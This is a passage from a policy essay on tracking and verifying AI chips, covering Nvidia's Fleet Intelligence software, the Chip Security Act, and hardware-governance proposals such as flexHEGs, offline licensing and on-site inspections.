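Chinese officials had their own worries about the same technology. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less capable chip, to keep selling to China under American export rules. The US government stopped those exports in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The Cyberspace Administration of China then summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor. According to CPO Magazine, the regulator said it had information from unnamed American security experts that the H20 could be tracked and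 remotely disabled.

No public evidence supported the accusation, but it resembled what Congress was considering. The committee's later text would cover chips exported to any foreign country, so GPUs that Nvidia sold legally to China would need a mechanism that reveals diversion. Nvidia therefore had to convince Beijing that its chips contained no such feature while American lawmakers were trying to require one.

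Nvidia answered both governments that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars all use Nvidia GPUs, and that a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

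Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency (NSA) developed and the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. It encrypted conversations but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. The administration asked manufacturers to adopt it voluntarily, at $16 to $26 a chip, and few did. In 1994 a researcher showed that only a 16-bit check protected the government's access. A computer could try the 65,536 possible values until the chip accepted a false one, and the user could then keep encrypting without the NSA being able to listen. The government ended the project in 1996.

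Reber used the case to show that backdoors help attackers, but the flaw that CPO Magazine describes helped the chip's own users by letting them give a false answer where the design required a true one. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an owner making it report the wrong location. The history supports Nvidia's claim that government access drives customers away, and it also suggests that a reporting system for AI chips needs strong protection against tampering by owners.

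Reber's argument was stronger against kill switches than against tracking. An attacker who took over a kill switch could shut down a hospital's scanners, while one who broke into a location service would learn only where the scanners were. Reber also did not rule out location software. He objected to comparisons with phone features such as "find my phone" because those are optional and the user controls them. He wrote that Nvidia had always supported monitoring software that ran with the user's knowledge and consent.

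### Optional software and an untested technology

The monitoring software that Nvidia announced four months later fit this description. Customers would opt in, install it themselves and decide what it reported. Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and added that they had no "hardware tracking technology", which didn't rule out locating them through software. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling.

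In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations also argued in a letter that the technology should be validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect.

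The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this was a Catch-22, because the associations opposed the deployment that would supply the evidence. It added that researchers already had working prototypes on the H100 and that GPUs already sent out detailed temperature and power readings. It also quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop".

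A prototype can show that a chip in a known place responds quickly to a landmark server, but not how many of a million chips on ordinary networks would be wrongly flagged. If location checks wrongly flagged one chip in 1,000 each month, an agency responsible for a million chips would get 1,000 false alarms a month. But a gradual rollout could measure that rate, and the committee's bill gave the government a year and a choice of methods.

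Nvidia was already preparing such a rollout, though it didn't describe it that way. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the service's general release on May 13. The service was free, and Nvidia promoted it as a way to waste less power and find failing parts early. Chuan Li, chief scientific officer at the cloud company Lambda, praised its alerts and reports. Nvidia didn't mention smuggling or export controls in its post.

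### CSET's assessment

The most thorough outside study, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, appeared in September. It compared methods by how well they verify a location, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily officials can repeat them. It favored a central system of timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It rated pings above other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail in their chips.

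They judged the cost "feasible but non-trivial". In the long run, pings cost less than inspections because the network's cost grows slowly as the number of chips rises. Suppose an inspection costs $10,000 and covers 1,000 GPUs. Inspecting 100,000 GPUs every month would cost $12 million a year, and inspecting a million would cost $120 million. A ping network that cost $20 million a year would be more expensive than inspecting the smaller fleet but much cheaper than inspecting the larger one. If the network flagged five data centers a month, inspecting just those would add $600,000 a year.

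CSET concluded that location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. A smuggler would have to keep chips offline, forge their replies or risk an inspector's visit. The three researchers also warned that the method had serious shortcomings that had received too little attention. One is that the method, by their figure, locates a GPU only to within 20 miles, so an inspector may still have several data centers to search.

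CSET advised BIS to let each company choose its own method at first and to require specific methods only after a testing period. It also recommended making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That would help with the 100 boxed GPUs in the earlier example, because that body would have to account for their absence instead of relying on the Malaysian company to report it.

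To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wanted a BIS-certified third party to run the landmarks and reporting servers. Fleet Intelligence does not meet this standard because Nvidia runs it, and Nvidia would lose sales by exposing a large customer as a smuggler. Owners also have a reason to prefer a third party, because the agent sends Nvidia data on how heavily they use their GPUs. This data isn't needed to locate a chip, but Nvidia could find it useful when negotiating the next sale.

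### From partner status to requirement

Nvidia's first enrollment requirement applied to customers in Southeast Asia. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that computing companies there had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A company could still decline to register, but it would give up that status.

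Six days later MIT Technology Review published an interview with Foster, by then a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the interview in detail. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm this, so the account depends on one lawmaker who wants the bill to pass. It is still plausible, given the earlier remark that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund attributed to Nvidia and the product the company was already distributing.

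By then, Nvidia's public objection had changed from whether location reporting was feasible to whether it was needed. When the magazine asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. That is hard to accept given the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips. One or two leading supercomputers may be a small share of a large country's computing power, but they are enough for a company to train an advanced model.

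Pressure on Nvidia rose that month. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, over the suspected smuggling of advanced GPUs to China. Megaspeed said the reports about its business lacked verifiable evidence. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced rules on remote access, because Chinese companies can rent GPUs located in other countries. The rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

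On November 30, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia now described the software as a tool for customers to verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It said that the service covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that its staff would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

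*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia had kept the literal terms of its earlier promises, since Fleet Intelligence is software, it can't disable a GPU, and customers know that they are running it. But Reber had defended monitoring software by saying that it was optional and that the user controlled it, and for neoclouds abroad it would no longer be optional. The change from voluntary to required took less than a year. EFF had warned in 2003 that being able to opt in gives owners weak protection once others start to expect them to do so.

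Customers had little reason to resist openly. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle", affected honest customers who had already passed background checks, and risked "vilifying an entire region". But if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval for GPUs, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". Someone who objects to a bank's attestation rules can look for another bank, but a neocloud that wants Nvidia's GPUs has to deal with Nvidia and the US government.

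The requirement also leaves large gaps. It applies only to neoclouds, so it would not have covered the Indian pharmaceutical company in Bloomberg's account. It doesn't cover neoclouds in the United States, although a smuggler could buy there too. On Hopper GPUs the service provides no attestation, so officials would have to trust readings from software on the customer's own servers. And a neocloud that enrolls most of its GPUs and resells the rest will pass every check unless someone counts the GPUs it still has.

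### The defense bill

A law could close some of these gaps, and supporters of the Chip Security Act tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In November, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for inclusion.

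House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said on November 30 that the defense bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott for the first time backed a group of bills that would tighten limits on chip sales to China. Politico called the endorsement significant, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Members of Scott's committee wanted those measures in the defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

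Huang was scheduled to testify before the same committee that day, at a public hearing on export controls and the American advantage in AI, according to IANS. By then Nvidia had become more accommodating. In its November announcement, it said it trusted Congress to decide which chips companies could sell to "countries of concern" and in what quantities. It also supported legislation to give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, but did not endorse the Chip Security Act.

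Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a bill requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. Smugglers could no longer avoid the system by never enrolling a chip, but legitimate owners could lose the use of a GPU if the licensing server failed or the government withdrew permission. Reber's warning about kill switches would apply directly to this design, though it applies only weakly to Fleet Intelligence.

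## What the cases imply for chips that must report against their owners' wishes

The five systems below all used attestation, but they left owners with very different amounts of control.

| System | Owner | Who judges the device | What it attests | Can owners refuse? | Promise to owners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palladium | People and companies with PCs | Any service that asks | The nexus and its agents | Yes, Windows would have worked without it | The user decides which nexus runs | Microsoft dropped the design in 2004 but kept the security chip |
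| Play Integrity | People with Android phones | Google | The phone, its system and the app | Only by giving up the apps that require it | Few, since Google leaves refusals to developers | In use, with stricter rules since 2025 |
| Web Environment Integrity | Visitors to websites | A verifier, on Android Google | That the device is trustworthy | Nobody found out | People could still browse without attestation | Google withdrew it in 2023 |
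| Private Access Tokens | People with Apple devices | Apple | That Apple approves of the device | Yes, by solving a CAPTCHA | Sites don't learn which device it is | In use |
| Fleet Intelligence | Companies with Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia | The GPU and its firmware | Not for neoclouds outside the US | Optional software and no kill switch | Nvidia announced in 2026 that those neoclouds must use it |

One possible explanation is that owners escaped attestation where they had alternatives, which fits most of the cases in the table. People could ignore Palladium and keep using Windows, and a visitor without one of Apple's tokens can solve a CAPTCHA instead. But a GrapheneOS user may need a second phone for a government app, and a foreign neocloud that objects to Fleet Intelligence has to stop buying from Nvidia.

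Web Environment Integrity fits this pattern less well, because Google withdrew it before anyone could try to refuse it. Switching browsers would not have helped a visitor to a site that demanded attestation tokens. The websites, though, had alternatives to attestation, such as CAPTCHAs.

One company's control of the default only partly explains why attestation succeeded. Microsoft controlled Windows and Google controlled Chrome, but Microsoft gave up Palladium and Google gave up Web Environment Integrity, both of which depended on other people's cooperation. Control mattered much more when a company needed nobody's help, as when Google tightened Play Integrity or Microsoft made Windows 11 require a security chip.

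Five cases are too few to settle the question, and the explanations overlap, because a company that controls the default often decides what alternatives exist. But if the first explanation is right, a government that uses attestation to enforce a rule would take away the protection that worked best for PC owners. It would have to remove the alternatives on purpose, since violators would otherwise buy AI chips that don't report. Any replacement protection for chip owners would have to come from the design of the system or from law.

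### Why an override fails here

Compliance attestation shows a regulator or treaty partner that an owner is keeping a rule. Suppose an agreement limits what 10,000 AI data centers may do, and 2 percent of them, or 200, break it. Suppose also that compliant data centers always pass the attestation check and 95 percent of violators fail it.

| | Sites that pass | Violators among them | Chance that a passing site is a violator |
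|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 9,810 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Half of the violators can override | 9,905 | 105 | 1.1% |
| All violators can override | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

With plain attestation, a pass lowers the chance of a violation from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. If every violator overrides the result, every site passes and the regulator learns nothing from the check. Even if only half of them do, a passing site is ten times as likely to be a violator as under plain attestation.

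Schoen's Owner Override helped the bank detect malware because the malware could not confirm an override at the machine. A regulator would be trying to detect violations by the owner, who can confirm one. Making the override visible to the regulator would not solve this, because using it would then amount to refusing to report. A holdback, which withholds some reports at random, would also fail because violators could hide among the sites whose reports were withheld.

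Designers of compliance systems have therefore asked for checks that owners cannot override. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, a security system that would check what an AI chip is doing. It required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip.

Owners who can't falsify a chip's reports can still have a say in what it reports, what happens if they refuse, and who checks the result. Each of these protections makes verification weaker, slower or more expensive.

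### Limits on what the chip reports

A regulator that enforces one rule doesn't need to know everything a chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which would observe everything going in and out. The second processors could combine their signed records into one statement about a whole data center, for example that the owner trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. The statement would not reveal the exact amount, the training data or the model.

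The owner and the regulator could agree in advance on a short list of facts for the chip to report, but the regulator couldn't then detect violations of rules that the list doesn't cover. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, considers reported totals too coarse. A company could stay below a training limit and still use an approved model for a banned purpose.

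Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, suggests a way to check much more without disclosing much more:

1. Equipment on the data center's network records evidence of every AI workload.
2. The owner keeps the evidence, and the verifier gets only signed hashes of it, so the owner can't rewrite the record later.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
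4. The owner puts the matching evidence into an isolated computer system, which checks it and releases only an answer in the agreed format.

If one workload in 10,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. The owner's secrets never leave the site, but somebody has to store the evidence and rerun part of the work. Cankaya hopes to keep the total cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

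An agreed list protects owners only while it stays short. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised the US government to get governance features built into all export-controlled data center chips. It noted that officials would not have to use the features immediately, and that once installed, the features would allow rapid responses to new developments. An owner could read this as a warning, because a chip bought under one rule could later be used to enforce a different one.

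Law could limit such additions. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggested that states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security and write protections into their laws or even their constitutions. They also wanted to keep its enforcement features off people's personal communication devices. These limits would slow the response to a new danger, because legislators or treaty partners would have to approve each new use. The limits would also depend on governments obeying their own laws.

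The chip itself could enforce some limits on the rules imposed on it. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, new rules could only be more permissive than the old ones, so owners would never have to accept stricter rules than those in force when they bought the chip. But nobody could make owners install a security fix either, and regulators couldn't add a restriction after discovering a new risk. Aarne and Petrie also describe a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights but expect to be too difficult for the first versions. It would always let sufficiently small groups of chips run any computation. This would prevent a government from suppressing small models everywhere, but also from stopping dangerous ones.

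### Refusal, failure and off switches

Aarne and Petrie write that owners could always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. But if refusal had no consequences, every violator would refuse. The rule therefore has to state a consequence in advance, and the choice of consequence matters a great deal to honest owners.

One possibility is to inspect the sites that refuse the check. Suppose the 190 violators who would have failed it refuse, and so do 190 honest sites worried about trade secrets. An inspector who visits all 380 finds a violation at half and can clear the rest. Verification becomes more expensive, but the honest sites keep operating.

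Under a harsher proposal from CNAS, a chip would need a license that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically, and an owner who refused a legally required check could lose the license. The research organization RAND described a similar scheme called offline licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that under RAND's scheme, a GPU with an expired license would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. All 380 sites would then lose nearly all their computing power, including the 190 that had broken no rule.

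Honest owners can also fail a check by accident. Cankaya points out that a mismatched hash doesn't show whether the owner cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software was wrong. If 1 percent of the 9,800 honest sites fail this way, 98 of them join the 190 violators, and about a third of the sites that fail are honest. An agreement would soon collapse if it treated every failure as cheating, but cheaters could blame malfunctions if it excused every failure. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice.

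These accidents are a good reason to let chips report without letting anyone disable them remotely. Petrie and Aarne's group add that a system used only for verification would give states no new power to coerce. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes the opposite approach and proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each of which would check for a current authorization.

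Without an off switch, a violator can keep running its chips until someone else acts. Punishment might not deter a terrorist group, and a powerful state might resist it. An off switch would also help with chips an owner reports as lost. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could move chips to a secret data center and claim they had gone missing. If those chips needed licenses, other states could have the licenses withheld, and it would matter less whether the claim was true.

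Yet off switches could make a treaty less stable. Aarne and Petrie modeled two rival states that have each agreed to restrain their AI development. Each can keep the agreement, which has a value of 1, or break it and restart the race. Breaking it doesn't pay as long as

U × (1 − c) × p < 1

Here U is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If U is 1.5 and c is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74 percent.

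When chips only report, a state that detects cheating can immediately resume racing with its own chips, so p stays near 50 percent. But if chips enforce the rules themselves, a state that has secretly learned to defeat the controls can race while its rivals' chips are still restricted. If that raises p to 80 percent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.08, and the state gains by cheating.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls from 74 to 56 percent. In the model, losing the race is also no better than a catastrophe, although Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to its rival than be destroyed. And reporting would be too slow if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in 2025. Still, the model shows that giving up the off switch can sometimes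 make an agreement stronger.

### Checks by the owner and by outsiders

If the reporting system is closed, an owner has to trust that it sends only the agreed facts and contains no secret way to disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the whole design to be open source, perhaps based on existing open security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Owners could read the firmware but not change it, because altered firmware would have to fail the check.

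Publishing the firmware also helps people who want to defeat it, though probably only a little. In a review of the CNAS and RAND proposals, Rohlf (2024) argued that a determined state would extract the firmware and study it anyway, so secrecy could not guarantee security.

Open firmware does not show that a particular chip matches the published design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to verify that a factory has made a chip as designed and finds that none is sufficient alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If a saboteur has altered 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is 63 percent, but it falls to about 10 percent if only 100 were altered. Aarne and Petrie also suggest distributing devices to buyers at random, so that the saboteur cannot arrange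 to buy the altered ones.

Owners also need a verifier they can trust. For export controls, CSET recommended that a certified third party do the verifying instead of the chipmaker. Rival states may not find a third party they both trust. For such states, Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each bloc, that locks unless both produce the same output. A back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. The second processor might raise the cost of the security system from 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost. It also creates a new risk for owners, because a fault in either processor could lock the device.

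Other designs monitor from outside the chip, so the chip does not have to be trusted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world. Cankaya also relies on network recording and would give the owner a copy of everything the monitoring equipment sends out, so that the owner could recompute the hashes and confirm that the equipment was not leaking secrets. These designs require the verifier to guard the cables and control who enters the building, which may bother an owner more than a reporting chip would.

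Owners should also be able to run the regulator's check on their own chips. They could then find faulty or stolen chips before a regulator accused them of anything, and could show why a result was wrong. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) predicts that accurate location reports would reduce the burden of export rules, because owners could use them to prove that they had not diverted their chips. But a violator who can run the check can also practice beating it. Cankaya assumes that states will secretly test attacks on copies of the equipment, and relies on several layers of defense to make a successful test harder to repeat at a guarded site.

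### Owners who can open the chip

Microsoft and Safford acknowledged that neither Palladium nor TCPA's chips were meant to withstand physical attacks by their owners. Microsoft added that the police could conceivably break the security chip in a PC they had seized. The owner of an AI chip has the same physical access as the police would in that case, and often much more money and time.

Researchers have since repeatedly found weaknesses in the protected areas of commercial processors, according to Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester. CNAS said that designers don't usually build commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

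Rohlf concluded that a system for enforcing export controls would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value. The same software flaw might be present in every chip, and an attacker who found it could defeat them all with little further effort. He compared the CNAS and RAND proposals to DRM.

Ansari sets a lower standard. For companies, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For states, which can afford sophisticated laboratories, tampering has to leave evidence that somebody can find later. Ansari argues that even a state could not practically open and alter thousands of chips one by one.

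Ansari and Rohlf are mostly describing different weaknesses. Ansari's standard works if an attacker has to alter each chip by hand, but Rohlf is right about a flaw that can be exploited on every chip at once. Neither weakness can be ruled out in advance, so several proposals combine attestation with physical inspection.

Inspectors can check for tampering by opening a random sample of chips. If an owner has altered 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data center, an inspector who examines 50 at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Examining 300 raises the chance to 95 percent. This assumes that the alterations leave visible evidence and that the owner can't predict which chips the inspector will choose.

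Repeated checks also favor the inspector. Cankaya assumes a state that breaks a treaty wants to keep the violation secret, so it has to avoid detection at every check. If each quarterly visit has a 20 percent chance of exposing the violation, the chance of exposure within three years is 93 percent. Inspection can therefore deter cheating even if any one visit will probably miss it.

On-site inspections are unpleasant for owners. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies them as established but invasive, and location checks based on signal delay as new but not invasive. CNAS wanted to begin with chips that reveal tampering to an occasional inspector and later develop ones secure enough to need fewer visits. Cankaya suggests that owners require inspection teams made up of people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another for attempts to steal secrets.

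Neither attestation nor inspection helps with a data center that nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would become unworkable before any other part of enforcement. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company. Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, but may miss smaller ones.

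This will matter more if dangerous AI systems come to need fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring each known chip would still work, although more owners could break the rules and enforcement would cost more. Protections designed for a few giant data centers might then have to serve thousands of smaller companies, most of which could not afford to examine firmware or supervise inspectors.

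### How the proposals differ

The main proposals differ most in who could stop a chip from working.

| Proposal | What it adds | Who could stop a chip remotely | Defense against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Verified claims and renewable licenses | The manufacturer or a regulator | Evidence of tampering and inspections at first, stronger chips later |
| RAND, as Ansari describes it | Offline licenses | Whoever issues the licenses | More research needed |
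| Petrie and colleagues, verification only | Verified claims | Nobody | A sealed enclosure that erases its keys if someone opens it, plus inspections |
| Petrie and colleagues, with enforced rules | Verified claims and automatic limits | A group of states | The same |
| Cankaya | Monitoring equipment outside the chip | Nobody | Continuous physical monitoring and random inspections |

CNAS and RAND began with export controls, in which one government sets rules for buyers in other countries. Petrie and colleagues, and later Cankaya, designed their systems for rival states that would check each other. This largely explains why the proposals protect owners differently. A government enforcing its own export rules can hold the licensing key, but a rival state would not buy chips that the other government could turn off.

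The proposals also differ in how soon they could be used. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties, such as reliable measurement of computation on the chip, were the least mature. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure enough hardware, and Ansari cites an estimate of another four years for enough of it to come into use. Inspectors, by contrast, could start now. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and four include kill switches.

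### Consent by treaty

Petrie and colleagues argue that states have a reason to accept chips that report on them. A government may be willing to restrain its AI companies only if it knows that its rivals are doing the same. By letting others verify its chips, it gets to verify theirs. A bank's customers don't have this reason to accept attestation, because they would learn nothing useful from each other's.

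Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency operates with the agreement of the states it inspects and can't shut down their nuclear facilities remotely. A treaty based on verification alone would resemble this arrangement. A country could stop cooperating, and the others would notice and respond.

Petrie and colleagues also describe treaties in which the chips enforce the rules, and acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve each change. Suppose a treaty has 100 votes and a new rule needs 67. A state with 34 votes can block a rule aimed at its own industry, but a state with 20 can't if all the others combine against it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason.

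A veto over new rules creates a different danger. To keep every chip up to date, each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chips would lock unless the states approved another. One state could then threaten to stop the world's AI chips by refusing to sign, so the approval process could act as an off switch even if nobody intended it to. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules. But if there are only three approving states, two of them could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If any one state could grant an extension, it might sign a new, stricter rule in public and secretly keep its own chips on the old one.

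Sovereignty is a harder problem for countries that don't make advanced chips. Ansari warns that remote control would give great power to the few states that do, above all the United States. Under enforced rules, a state with its own factories could eventually leave the treaty by making unrestricted chips. A state without factories could genuinely consent when it signed but could not effectively withdraw, because it would have to keep following the rules or lose the use of chips it had already bought.

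A treaty also records the consent of governments, but companies own many of the chips. Cankaya's design treats a government and all its companies as one party, which makes sense to a rival that suspects them of working together. But a cloud company may want protection from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors. The treaty can require that the company's secrets stay in the building, but only domestic law can give it a right to challenge an order or an unfair result.

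Petrie and colleagues respond to the general worry about abuse by arguing that governments won't adopt anything like their system unless they believe AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that believed this would impose some oversight anyway, they argue, and flexHEGs could make it more private and more open to outside scrutiny. This is a good argument for choosing flexHEGs over cruder surveillance once governments have decided to act, but a weaker one for installing the hardware beforehand.

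Yet the hardware may well come before any international agreement. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to grow out of commercial security features and American export controls, and to become part of an agreement only later. *Near-Term Verification Methods* likewise presents export enforcement as a chance to test mechanisms for future AI treaties. When governments began to negotiate, buyers in their countries would already own reporting chips, having accepted the reporting as a condition of sale. Those governments could still bargain over which facts the chips report, who verifies them and the consequences of refusal, but they would have much less room to bargain over whether the chips should report at all.
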